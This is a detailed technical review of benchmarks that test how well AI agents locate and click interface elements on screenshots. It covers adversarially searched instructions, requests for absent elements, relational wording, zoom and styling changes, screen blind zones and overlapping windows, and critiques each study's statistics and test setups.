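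A fixed set of descriptions can miss the ones that are hardest for a particular model, so Jandial and colleagues built a program to search for them. It starts with ordinary descriptions of an element and records which ones the model gets right. GPT-4.1 then analyses why those were easy and plans harder ones, for example by referring to a nearby element that looks similar. The program tests the new descriptions on the model and repeats until it has found five that the model gets wrong or has run ten rounds.

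Many instructions fail because they are inaccurate. If GPT-4.1 describes a blue icon as green, a miss is little evidence of a weakness in the tested model. In the last step, GPT-4.1 compares the failing instructions with one another and with the screenshot, discards the inaccurate ones and chooses the clearest of the rest.

The researchers ran this on 50 screenshots with two models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B, and checked the chosen instructions by hand. Up to 84% of these were correct descriptions that the model failed to follow. This "success rate" is the share of failing instructions that were valid. It doesn't measure how many screenshots the program made the model fail on, or how often the model fails in use. Without the last step, the valid share for UGround fell from 82.1% to 62.0%, so more than a third of the apparent failures would have been GPT-4.1's mistakes.

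Other models varied widely on the instructions behind UGround-V1-7B's valid failures. Operator failed 12.5% of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed 34.4% and Jedi-7B failed 75.0%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 32 instructions, in which case each instruction changes a model's failure rate by about three points. Still, Operator followed most of the descriptions, which suggests that they were clear enough to follow.

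A search like this can show that a weakness exists and give developers examples to check for a pattern. The examples can't be used to estimate how common the weakness is, because the program selects instructions for their difficulty. That estimate requires a sample chosen without looking at the model's answers.

### Asking for something that is not there

All the instructions so far refer to something that is on the screen. In practice, an agent may look for a button that a redesign has removed, or its planner may wrongly treat a program as open. The agent should then report that the element is missing, but a model that always returns a click point will click something else.

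OSWorld-G's refusal category has 54 instructions that a model should refuse, such as one to open Firefox on a screen that shows no sign of it. Xie and colleagues tested 13 models, and eight never refused, including Operator, all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and both UI-TARS models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, refusing 38.9% of the instructions.

Overall, though, UI-TARS-72B scored higher, with 57.1% to Gemini's 45.2%. Refusal items make up less than 10% of the benchmark, so failing all of them lowers a model's score by at most 9.6 points. If the overall scores cover all 564 items, UI-TARS hit about 63% of the targets that were present and Gemini about 46%. Gemini would have the higher average only if more than about 31% of requests were for absent elements. Most users' share of such requests is probably lower, but an agent that clicks "Delete account" because it can't find "Delete draft" does more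 harm than one that clicks just outside the right button.

*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test of this, GUI-HalluBench, which has 2,000 items from phone, web and desktop screens, half in English and half in Chinese. About 60% ask for a plausible element that is absent, such as 17 November on a calendar page that doesn't include that date. The other 40% ask for an element that is present alongside a lookalike, such as a "Tennis" icon near one for "Table Tennis". AI models suggested the items, human annotators selected and corrected them, and three more annotators checked each one.

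For absent elements, the researchers report a rejection rate, the share of requests that the model turns down. A response counts as a rejection only if it contains no coordinates and makes clear that the element isn't there. The table shows English results for seven models.

| Model | Lookalike present: correct (%) | Element absent: rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 69.4 |
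| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 67.8 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0 | 62.5 |
| Jedi-7B | 63.3 | 43.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8 | 41.1 |
| SeeClick-9.6B | 38.3 | 25.1 |

Jedi-7B is much better than Gemini 2.0 at choosing between similar-looking elements but much worse at rejecting instructions that match nothing on the screen. Most models trained specifically for GUI work have low rejection rates, perhaps because nearly all their training examples had a valid target, but GUI-Owl-7B is an exception.

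Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors come from poor parsing, where parsing means listing everything on the screen with its position. Models that parsed well did tend to make fewer errors, but GPT-4o is a clear exception. Only 4.3% of the elements it listed on English screens matched a real one, yet its rejection rate was among the highest.

How often models refuse absent elements depends heavily on the test. The five models that appear in both studies, including UI-TARS-7B and Jedi-7B, refused at most 7.4% of the absent elements in OSWorld-G but 35% to 44% of the English ones in GUI-HalluBench. The items and prompts differ, so neither figure is a model's true rejection rate.

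The GUI-HalluBench prompt requires the model to output only four coordinates, so a model can reject a request only by disobeying the format instruction. Some of the wrong answers may come from models that would have reported a missing element if they had been allowed to. A fairer prompt would offer "not found" as a valid answer. Evaluators would then also need to check how often models gave that answer for elements that were present, since a model that refused every request would have a rejection rate of 100%.

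Training can help, but the choice of examples seems to matter. Xie and colleagues included more than 2.6 million refusal examples in Jedi's training data, made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, yet Jedi-7B refused only four of OSWorld-G's 54 impossible requests. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture that included 10,000 screens with lookalikes or plausible missing elements. Its rejection rate rose from 67.8% to 74.3% in English and from 69.6% to 76.9% in Chinese, and it also got better at telling lookalikes apart. In *HalluClear*, Jin (2026) likewise reports fewer hallucinations after training on only 9,000 samples. An instruction paired with a random screenshot is usually easy to recognise as a mismatch, so it may teach a model little about requests that almost fit the screen. However, the base models also differed, and no one has compared the two kinds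 of example on the same base model.

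## What a low score on relational instructions measures

Wang and colleagues interpret the 27- to 56-point drops on relational instructions as a lack of spatial reasoning. But a model could also lose those points because it can no longer look for the target's name, because it clicks the landmark instead of the target, because the instruction fits several elements, or because it can't find the right part of the screen. Developers need to know which of these causes the drop, since training a model on words like "above" helps only if the model misunderstands them.

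### Other explanations for the drop

A direct instruction contains the text on the target, so a model can often succeed just by finding that text. This shortcut sometimes fails, as when Wang and colleagues told a model to click the "First Name" textbox and it clicked the label "First Name" instead of the box beneath it. If models rely heavily on matching text, their scores of about 90% on direct instructions overstate how well they understand the screen, and part of the drop on relational instructions comes from losing the shortcut.

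A relational instruction also contains text from the screen, but that text belongs to the landmark, so a model that matches text will tend to click the landmark. In a test from *GUI-Primitives*, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked for the element above "replace" and clicked the "replace" button.

Some instructions may be ambiguous, because a landmark can have several elements on the same side. For example, "Back" and "Next" buttons might sit side by side above a wide email field. If the field is the nearest element to both, it is the landmark for both, and "the button above 'Email'" fits either. The manual review should have removed such cases, but Wang and colleagues give no human score on the relational instructions to confirm it.

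Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole drop. GTA1-7B hit 66% of the targets with relational instructions and UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 35%, so on at least three in ten of these targets, GTA1 must have succeeded where UI-TARS failed. The instructions for most of those targets were probably clear enough to follow.

A model may also choose the right element but give the wrong coordinates. In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues describe this as common on large, complex screenshots. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly described "Notifications" as between two other menu entries, then clicked somewhere else. Coordinate errors can't explain much of the drop in GUI-Perturbed, though, because the same models hit about 90% of the same targets when the instruction named them.

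### Sorting clicks by where they land

A hit rate counts a click on the wrong side of the landmark and a click on a distant toolbar as the same miss. Jahin and Parvez designed GUI-Primitives, published in August 2026, to tell these errors apart. It has 994 instructions in 497 pairs. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot and landmark, but the relation changes, for example from "left of" to "right of", so the target of each instruction is the distractor, or wrong candidate, for the other. A model that always clicks the more eye-catching of the two elements gets exactly one instruction in the pair right.

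The benchmark covers seven relations, with 142 items each. Real screenshots from UI-Vision supply 290 items. The other 704 use screens generated by a program, each with a toolbar, a sidebar, a grid of tiles and sometimes a dialog box. All items on containment (inside or outside a panel) and occlusion (visible or partly covered) use generated screens, because existing datasets of real screens don't label these relations on a large scale.

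Jahin and Parvez tested 19 models. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, hitting 31.3% of all targets and 32.4% of a human-checked set of 185. GPT-5 hit 26.5% overall and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 22.0%. These averages hide large differences between relations. Opus hit at least 80% of the targets described by their place in a list, which implies about 23% on the other six relations combined.

The researchers then sorted all 18,886 responses by whether the click landed on the target, the distractor or neither. The rows below add up to slightly less than 100% because some responses contained no usable coordinates.

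| Relation | Target (%) | Distractor (%) | Neither (%) | Correct among clicks on a candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left / right | 14.8 | 1.6 | 83.2 | 90.3 |
| Above / below | 16.1 | 1.7 | 79.2 | 90.4 |
| Nearest / farthest | 6.1 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 89.1 |
| Place in a list | 31.1 | 6.8 | 60.3 | 82.0 |
| Same row / column | 4.7 | 1.7 | 92.5 | 72.8 |
| Visible / covered | 6.1 | 4.9 | 88.1 | 55.4 |
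| Inside / outside | 3.2 | 2.6 | 91.9 | 54.8 |

When models clicked one of the two candidates, they usually clicked the right one for the first four relations, but did no better than about chance for occlusion and containment. Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures come from not finding the candidates, rather than from misunderstanding the relation.

Some of the misses come from stronger models. On the 185 checked items, Opus clicked a candidate only 62 times, but 60 of those clicks (96.8%) were correct. People scored 96.9% when choosing between the two candidates, but their task was easier because they saw both candidates marked, while the models had to find them.

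*FineState-Bench* (2025), a test of precise interface control, also identifies localization (finding the right position) as the main bottleneck. Supplying ideal localization raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate by 14.9%. The best models scored 32.8% on that benchmark. If the gain is in percentage points on the same measure, Gemini would still fail more than half the time with perfect localization.

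### What a click on neither can mean

The "neither" group mixes several kinds of failure, some of which involve the relation. A model hits neither candidate if it ignores "above" and clicks the landmark, or if it confuses left with right but clicks something other than the designated distractor. Jahin and Parvez found that 28% of Opus's misses and 21% of GPT-5's landed on or near the landmark. "Near" means within one diagonal of the landmark's box, so these figures may include clicks that narrowly missed a neighbouring target.

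Some clicks on neither candidate may be reasonable answers. One instruction asks for the icon farthest from "current file directory". That element and both candidates are in a sidebar, and the models clicked the toolbar at the top of the screen, which could be farther away. Similarly, a toolbar may contain several controls in the same row as "Paste". The human checkers rejected only 11 of 196 instructions as unclear, but they may have been more lenient because they could see which two elements were in question.

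The high accuracy among clicks on a candidate may also overstate how well the model handles relations, because it excludes every item on which the model clicked elsewhere, and those may be the items with the hardest relations. When Jahin and Parvez also counted clicks within one box diagonal of a candidate's centre, accuracy on the first four relations fell to between 69% and 77%.

Only 150 of the 2,758 clicks on a candidate were on real screenshots, and GPT-5 and Opus made 70 of those, with 91% correct. The published percentages imply that the other 17 models made 80 such clicks and got about 48 right, or 60%, which is not clearly better than guessing. The claim that models understand the relation but can't find the elements therefore rests mainly on artificial screens and, for real ones, on two strong models.

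A model can sometimes hit a target on an artificial screen without reading the screen, because these screens share a layout that makes the target's position partly predictable. When the researchers replaced each screenshot with one from another item with the same relation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still hit 14.8% of the targets, compared with 22.0% with the correct screenshots.

Jahin and Parvez also report a looser measure, which counts a click as correct if it falls within two box diagonals of the target's centre. For a square target, this circle has about 25 times the target's area. The median artificial target covers 1.3% of the image, so the circle covers up to a third of the image. On artificial screens, seven models scored between 62% and 76% on this measure. The researchers take these scores as a sign that the models were only slightly off, but Llama-3.2-11B scored 62% even though it gave coordinates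 at or near the top-left corner on 46% of all items.

### Does the relation word confuse the models?

Another part of the GUI-Primitives paper compares how often a model gets both instructions in a pair right with how often it would if the two results were independent, which is a² for a model with a hit rate of a. The actual share was usually lower, which the researchers present as evidence that the relation word, not the picture, causes the errors.

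This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that most failures come from not finding the candidates. It is also weak evidence because the expected numbers are tiny. At a hit rate of 15%, a model should get both instructions right on 2.25% of pairs, or 1.6 of the 71 pairs for each relation, so it could easily get none by chance.

The formula also assumes that both instructions are equally hard. If a model hits 23.5% of "left of" targets and 6.5% of "right of" targets, its average is still 15%, but the expected share of pairs in which it hits both targets falls to 1.5%. Elsewhere in the paper, Jahin and Parvez acknowledge that other factors affect this measure and that interpreting it requires the sorted clicks.

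Clicking the same place for opposite instructions is a more direct sign that a model is ignoring the relation. Opus did this in 25% of its failed pairs and Qwen in 37%. However, two clicks count as the same place if the distance between them is within 10% of the screenshot's shorter side. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, that is 108 pixels, enough to span several toolbar icons.

### Marking the two candidates

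If models understand the relation but can't find the candidates, showing them the candidates should solve the problem. Jahin and Parvez placed a numbered mark on each candidate and asked models for the number of the correct mark. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 22% to 57%, and OS-Atlas-7B's from 10% to 52%. Opus's rose only from 31% to 40%, which was not statistically significant.

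Guessing between two marks gives 50%, so OS-Atlas gained 42 points without showing that it could tell the candidates apart, and Qwen did only slightly better. Only GPT-5's result clearly supports the researchers' explanation. If GPT-5 either knew the answer or guessed, its score of 87% implies that it knew the answer about 74% of the time.

Opus's result is harder to explain. It almost always chose correctly when it clicked a candidate on an unmarked screen, yet it scored below chance with marks. Jahin and Parvez suggest that Opus already does for itself what the marks do for other models, but that wouldn't explain a score below 50%. The marks or the answer format may have lowered its accuracy, as they seem to have done for Qwen on lists, where accuracy fell from 81% to about 49%.

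### How much comes from the test setup

On the real screenshots, six of the seven models with published breakdowns hit none of the targets, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 2.8%. The paper reports essentially zero accuracy for every model, but GPT-5 and Opus together appear to have hit about 11%, based on its sorted clicks.

Part of the problem may be how the models received the images. When a company's server shrinks a large screenshot, the model gives coordinates for the smaller version. In Jahin and Parvez's first run of GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, this affected about 1,500 of the 1,581 items. They fixed it by shrinking every image to at most 1,500 pixels on its longer side and converting the coordinates back. On GUI-Primitives, the share of GPT-5's failed pairs with nearly identical clicks then fell from 41% to 24%, so part of what had looked like a failure to understand relations was a software error.

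The fix may not have worked fully for every Claude model. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives a limit of 1.15 million pixels for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. A widescreen image 1,500 pixels across has about 1.27 million, so the server would shrink it again, by about 5%. A click meant for a point 1,200 pixels from the left edge would then land about 56 pixels too far left. The median target on the real screenshots would be about 25 pixels square at that size, so a click that far off would miss it. This could help explain why Haiku hit none of these targets, but Jahin and Parvez would have to check their saved images to be sure.

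Opus 4.7 accepts images up to 2,576 pixels across, so the second shrinking wouldn't affect it. It still lost detail, because a target 25 pixels across could have been about 43 at full resolution. besthub.dev's *Claude Opus 4.7’s Visual and Long‑Context Leap* gives its ScreenSpot-Pro score as 69.0% at low resolution and 79.5% at high resolution. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* also gives 79.5%, but lists 69.0% as the score of the older Opus 4.6. If the first account is right, lower resolution reduces Opus 4.7's score by about ten points, far too little to explain a fall from around 80% to 11%.

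The best check on the setup would be to compare Jahin and Parvez's ScreenSpot-Pro scores with the developers'. Jahin and Parvez ran ten models on that benchmark but show the results only as points on a graph. If their score for Opus were well below the developer's 79.5%, the setup would probably be lowering its GUI-Primitives score too.

The screens themselves are also hard. Even on UI-Vision's basic instructions, UI-TARS-72B misses more than two-thirds of the targets. GUI-Primitives has no direct instructions for its targets, so it can't show how many the models would have hit if the instructions had named them. GUI-Perturbed includes that comparison and used the same image settings for both kinds of instruction, so it is better evidence that the wording matters, though it doesn't show where the misses landed.

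### Left and right

The two studies differ on which direction is easier. GUI-Perturbed's three models did better on "right" than on "left", but in GUI-Primitives 15 of 19 models did better on "left of", and the average advantage across all 19 was 17 points. When models clicked a candidate, they chose the correct one 97% of the time for "left of" and 72% for "right of".

Jahin and Parvez suggest that models favour the left because many interfaces put their main controls there. A leftover scaling error, which grows with distance from the left edge, could also favour the left. But it would favour the top too, whereas 12 of the 19 models did slightly better on "below" than on "above". Strong open models, which don't depend on a company's server, also did better on the left.

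Neither study separates the effect of the direction word from the effect of the target element. In both, "left of" and "right of" instructions have different targets, which may differ in size, label or distance from the landmark. GUI-Primitives keeps the landmark the same within a pair but still changes the target. A better test would describe a button that sits between two others as both "right of Save" and "left of Print", so that the target stays the same while the word changes. Until someone runs that test, the opposite results could reflect the different pages and artificial screens in the two studies.

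### Perception or reasoning

Researchers disagree about what ability relational instructions test. *VenusBench-GD* (2025), a benchmark with six types of grounding task, classes spatial grounding as basic perception and has a separate category for reasoning. But Wang and colleagues describe failures on similar instructions as failures of spatial reasoning. An axis label describes how researchers wrote the items and doesn't explain why a model gets them wrong.

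The cause of a wrong click may not matter to someone deciding whether to use an agent, because the harm is the same. Anthropic advises developers whose agents click the wrong element to describe the element by name, appearance and position together, as in "click the blue Submit button in the bottom-right of the form".

Someone trying to fix the model needs to know what caused the drop, and adding two more instructions per target to GUI-Perturbed would help to find out. "Click the 'Submit' button above 'Email'" would show whether mentioning a relation and a landmark misleads a model that also has the name. "Click the button" would show how often the model hits the target by guessing. If a model scored about 90% with both name and position, the landmark would not be misleading it, and the drop would come from losing the name. Researchers would still need to record the position of every element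 on the screen to tell whether, without the name, the model misread the relation or couldn't find the landmark.

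## Changing the screen: zoom, styling and target position

A page at 70% browser zoom has the same buttons with the same labels, so a robust agent should still be able to click them. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing hit rates on GUI-Perturbed's 390 original screens with hit rates on three altered versions of each.

### Three changes to the page

The first version scales the page to 70%. The second applies a different visual theme, such as neobrutalism (thick outlines and bold colours) or glassmorphism (translucent panels), and shuffles elements so buttons appear in a different order. The third shrinks the text to 80% of its size, but never below 11 pixels.

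The change to the text is mild. It shrinks text 16 pixels high to 12.8 pixels, and text 12 pixels high only to 11. The researchers did not test larger text, which many people with poor eyesight use.

Three models, two kinds of instruction, and runs with and without reasoning give 12 comparisons for each change. Each comparison has 390 matched pairs, making 4,680 pairs for each change. A pair is one model's results for the same target and kind of instruction on the original and altered screens.

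### Flips and net change

Let b be the number of pairs in which a hit becomes a miss, c the number in which a miss becomes a hit, and n the total number of pairs. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{net change} = 100\cdot\frac{b-c}{n}$$

The flip rate is the share of outcomes that changed in either direction. The net change is the fall in the hit rate, in percentage points. If 50 hits become misses and 50 misses become hits, the net change is zero even though 100 outcomes changed.

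| Change | Hits that became misses | Misses that became hits | Flip rate (%) | Net change (points) | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5 | 5.2 | 9 of 12 |
| New theme and order | 378 | 320 | 14.9 | 1.2 | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 0 of 12 |

Zoom and restyling changed almost the same number of outcomes, but zoom did about four times as much net harm. The contrast is clearest for GTA1-7B with relational instructions, where each change flipped 21.5% of outcomes. The published percentages imply that zoom turned 115 hits into misses and 53 misses into hits, while restyling turned 83 hits into misses and 85 misses into hits. Someone looking only at GTA1's hit rate would have concluded that restyling had no effect.

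### Testing whether the harm is real

McNemar's test checks whether the difference between b and c is larger than chance would explain. If a change did no systematic harm or good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so b and c should be about equal. Pairs whose outcome stayed the same say nothing about the direction, so the test ignores them. The version that Wang and colleagues used, with a small correction for whole-number counts, is

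$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and researchers usually call such a result significant. With fewer than 25 flips, Wang and colleagues calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

For zoom, the totals give (244 − 1)² / 726, or about 81, which is far above the significance threshold of 3.84. For restyling, they give (58 − 1)² / 698, or about 4.7, which is also above it. But the test assumes the pairs are independent, and these totals count the same 390 screens 12 times. If one button is hard to find after restyling, it may cause several of the flips.

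Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each of the 12 comparisons separately. Zoom did significant harm in nine of them. Restyling did so in one, which could easily happen by chance in 12 tests. Zoom's effect also remains under a much harsher correction of the totals, which assumes that all 12 results for each screen always changed together. The value for zoom would then fall only to about 7, and the value for restyling to about 0.4.

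Restyling may still do a little harm, since 390 pairs are too few to detect a drop of one point reliably.

### How much each model loses at 70% zoom

The table gives hit rates averaged over runs with and without reasoning.

| Model | Direct, original (%) | Direct, 70% zoom (%) | Drop (points) | Relational, original (%) | Relational, 70% zoom (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 3.6 | 65.8 | 57.8 | 7.9 |
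| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 6.2 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 3.3 | 45.0 | 40.1 | 4.9 |

The drops range from 3 to 8 points, much less than the 27 to 56 points lost on relational instructions. Every drop is statistically significant except Qwen's on direct instructions. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as strongest for relational instructions, but UI-TARS lost slightly more points on direct ones.

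If the separate drops from relational wording and zoom added together, GTA1 would fall from its original score on direct instructions to about 62% on relational instructions at 70% zoom. It scored 57.8%, but the difference could be chance, as the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 52.9% to 62.7%. UI-TARS scored 29.6%, close to the 28.8% predicted by the same calculation.

### Why unstable answers matter

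Restyling barely changed the average, but it turned about one in nine of the original hits into misses. A company that has checked an agent on its own website could find that, after a redesign, the agent fails at some steps that people rely on. The average could hide this because the agent would also complete other steps that it used to fail.

Much smaller changes can have a similar effect. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) added a 28-pixel border to the screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro and ran GTA1-7B with and without it. The border turned 7.3% of all outcomes from hits into misses and 7.8% from misses into hits, so the hit rate hardly moved. But the click point shifted by an average of 193 pixels, much more than the width of a typical target. Predictions were least stable on high-resolution screenshots and for small targets.

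A flip rate of 15% is therefore weak evidence that a model is sensitive to styling in particular, since a plain border can cause as many flips. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often outcomes flip when a model sees the same screenshot twice. If the models' answers vary at random, some flips would have happened without any change to the page. Running each original screen twice would give a baseline flip rate to subtract.

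The instability can be useful, because a model that misses a target in one view may hit it in another. GTA1 hit 49.8% of targets in a single run, but at least one of two clicks was correct for 57.5% of them. Zhang, Pan and colleagues gave the model several crops of each screenshot and chose the spot where most of its clicks landed, since correct clicks cluster and wrong ones tend to scatter. This raised GTA1's score to 61.7% without further training.

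### Does zoom hurt because targets move or because they shrink?

Wang and colleagues suggest that models memorise where elements usually are at a fixed scale. As evidence, they cite clicks that landed where the target had been before the page shrank.

But zooming out also makes targets smaller. A button 40 pixels wide extends 20 pixels either side of its centre, but at 70% zoom it extends 14. A click 17 pixels to the side of the centre hits the larger button and misses the smaller one, even if the model has found the right element both times. The smaller button also has about half the area, so the model has less detail to recognise it by.

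The restyling result is evidence against the explanation based on memorised positions, because shuffling the buttons also moves elements but did little net harm. This evidence isn't decisive, since the shuffle may have moved many targets only a short distance, and some themes may have made buttons larger and easier to hit.

Losing detail can lower hit rates even when a target's relative position in the image stays the same. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) limited ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots to about 200,000 pixels, the equivalent of a square 448 pixels wide. OS-Atlas's hit rate fell from 82.3% to 44.9% and UGround-V1's from 86.8% to 70.2%. The average again hides an uneven drop, as UGround lost 26 points on web text and less than two on phone text. By comparison, blurring the image or changing its colours or contrast lowered either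 model's hit rate by at most 5.3 points.

Newer models can have the same problem. *GUI-Lens* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly crops and enlarges the part of the screen where the target seems to be. One model that sees each screenshot at about 0.65 megapixels hit 7.5% of targets when it clicked directly and 69.5% with the method. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 26.6% to 72.9%. According to the paper, these models recognise the right control but see it too coarsely to place the click.

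However, enlarging every screenshot can make a model less accurate. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) reports that cropping every ScreenSpot-v2 screenshot in this way lowered a model's hit rate from 81.8% to 77.2%, because easy items lost useful context. It also took more than 11 times as long. The paper recommends zooming in only when the model's repeated predictions disagree.

Separating the two explanations requires moving a target without changing its size.

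### Moving one icon across the screen

*ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of target position by pasting the same icon in many places on a screenshot and asking the model to click it. It uses ten high-resolution desktop screenshots and three icons: a red star, a red circle with "OK" in it, and a clock next to the word "clock". Each screenshot is divided into a grid of 40 by 40 cells, and each icon is placed once in every cell, giving 10 × 3 × 1,600 = 48,000 probes per model.

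A blind zone is a part of the screen where a model's hit rate is markedly lower for the same target and instruction. Li, Sun and colleagues use two definitions:

- To measure how severe the problem is, they count every cell with a hit rate below 80%. A model may have many such cells or none.
- To test real screenshots, they take the worst 20% of each model's cells, which is 320 cells. Every model then has a zone of the same size, even if its performance is nearly uniform.

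The next table gives the severity measure for the five models they tested. The last column follows from the paper's overall and blind-zone hit rates.

| Model | Cells below 80% (% of screen) | Hit rate in those cells (%) | Hit rate in the other cells (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.2 | 70.5 | 94 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22.0 | 47.4 | 97 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6 | 19.5 | 96 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.3 | 66.5 | 90 |
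| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62.8 | 64.8 | 88 |

Qwen3-VL-32B is the most striking case. It hit the icon about 61% of the time overall, but almost always in slightly more than half of the screen and only about one time in five in the rest, including a band near the middle.

The area column can mislead because each cell's score comes from only 30 probes. UI-TARS hit about 73% of all probes. A model with that hit rate everywhere on the screen would score below 80% in roughly 72% of the cells, a larger share than UI-TARS had. The large area therefore partly reflects a low overall hit rate and is not by itself evidence of a blind zone.

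The comparison between the two Qwen models is also imperfect. Li, Sun and colleagues chose icon sizes that made the task neither too hard nor too easy, and gave the 8B model smaller icons than the others. The 8B model still did best, so its lead would probably have been larger with icons of the same size.

### Do the weak areas matter on real screens?

An icon pasted onto a screenshot is artificial, so the researchers checked whether the zones also predicted failures on ScreenSpot-Pro. They used the second definition and compared targets inside each model's worst 20% of cells with those outside.

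| Model | Targets outside the zone (%) | Targets inside the zone (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.9 | 36.8 | 16.1 |
| GTA1-7B | 49.0 | 34.7 | 14.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.9 | 30.6 | 10.3 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 50.7 | 41.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.7 | 47.6 | 7.1 |

All five models did worse inside their zones, by an average of 11.3 points. But such a gap would barely lower a benchmark score. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3% overall, which implies that about 16% of the targets were in its zone. If it had done as well on those targets as on the others, its overall score would have been only 2.6 points higher.

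Some of the gap comes from the type of target in the zone rather than its position. For the 8B model, the gap is 9.9 points among icons and 7.1 among text targets, compared with 16.1 overall. The overall gap is larger because icons are harder and, according to the published percentages, make up about half of the targets inside the zone but only 35% of those outside. With the same mix in both places, the gap would be about 8 points.

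The size of the 8B model's gap also depends on the choice of grid. With finer grids, it was about 12 points. Using the worst 10% of cells raised it to 19.1 points, and using the worst 30% lowered it to 11.3. The gap persisted in every version, but its exact size is uncertain.

Surprisingly, Qwen3-VL-32B has the worst zones on the probes but the smallest gap on real targets. The second definition may explain part of this, because it counts only the worst 20% of cells as the model's zone. Almost half of the model's cells scored below 80% on the probes, so many weak cells end up in the comparison group. The model may also handle real controls better than pasted stars and clocks. Either way, a developer can't use the severity of a zone on the probes to predict how many real clicks will fail.

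The zones do not seem to depend on the particular screenshots. When the researchers mapped UI-Venus again with ten new backgrounds, about 289 of the 320 worst cells were the same. Two random sets of that size would share about 64.

### Moving real targets in and out

The strongest evidence comes from moving the ScreenSpot-Pro targets. The researchers shifted the whole screenshot, and whatever went off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. For example, shifting a 3,840-pixel-wide screenshot 1,000 pixels to the right moves a button from pixel 3,000 to pixel 160. The button's size and appearance stay the same, and so does the instruction.

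Moving targets into a model's blind zone lowered its hit rate by an average of 17.6 points, with drops of 30.2 for GTA1 and 28.8 for UI-TARS. Moving targets out of the zone raised the hit rate by an average of 8.1 points, and by 15.8 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

Shifting a screenshot also cuts windows in two and puts menus in strange places, which could lower hit rates regardless of the blind zone. To check this, the researchers shifted other screenshots so that targets stayed on the same side of the boundary. Hit rates fell by only 0.6 points for targets that stayed outside the zone and 0.4 points for those that stayed inside, so the cuts and odd layouts explain little of the effect.

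The gain from moving targets out was smaller than the loss from moving them in, possibly because the targets that started inside were harder to begin with. For example, a better position doesn't help a model recognise an unfamiliar icon.

Given these results, smaller targets seem a more likely cause of most of the zoom effect than memorised positions. If models relied heavily on finding each element in its usual place, the shifts that stayed outside the blind zone should have done more harm. GTA1 and UI-TARS appear in both studies, which makes the comparison more useful. Zooming out could also move some targets into a blind zone, so shrinking targets without moving their centres would test the effect of size alone.

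Blind zones could also distort comparisons between "left of" and "right of", such as those in *GUI-Primitives*. The target of a "right of" instruction is further right than its landmark, and some models, including GTA1 and UI-TARS, are weaker towards the right side of the screen.

Li, Sun and colleagues found no simple fault behind the zones. The errors inside the 8B model's zone pointed in no consistent direction, so adding a fixed correction to its coordinates would not help. They suspect gaps in the training data. Their study covers open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so it can't show whether frontier models have similar zones.

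### Windows that cover the target

On a real desktop, another window may hide part of the target. *WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) tests this using 585 screenshots of single Windows applications, with 1,356 instructions. A program pastes several windows onto a desktop background and controls how many there are, how similar they are and how much of the target is visible.

They first changed one factor at a time. Extra windows did little harm if they did not cover the target. The three best models (UGround, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B) still scored between 70% and 80% with up to 12 windows. Covering the target did far more damage, and the same models fell from above 75% when the whole target was visible to below 20% when only 30% to 50% was visible.

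Windows with similar controls also had little effect, but in that test they were always behind the target's window, so a model could succeed by choosing the control in front. In one of the paper's examples, UGround was told to click the "Like" button in a video player and clicked an identical icon in the background.

The researchers then made all three factors harder at once. The table shows InfiGUI's hit rate and the share of target boxes that people judged correct.

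| Level | Windows | Visible part of target (%) | InfiGUI hits (%) | Correct target boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90 | 61.6 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80 | 44.9 | 97.4 |
| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70 | 21.4 | 91.6 |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50 | about 10–11 | 79.6 |

InfiGUI scored above 80% on single windows but about 20 points lower at level 2, where at least four-fifths of the target is still visible. Zhao and colleagues describe level 2 as common usage, though they chose the settings to test the models rather than to match how often people's desktops look like this.

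The lowest scores are less reliable than the others. At level 5, about a fifth of the boxes were wrong, and 15.4% of the items had more than one valid target. Even a perfect model might therefore score only about 80%, which is still far above 11%. The paper gives no human hit rate for these screens, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap a person could close.

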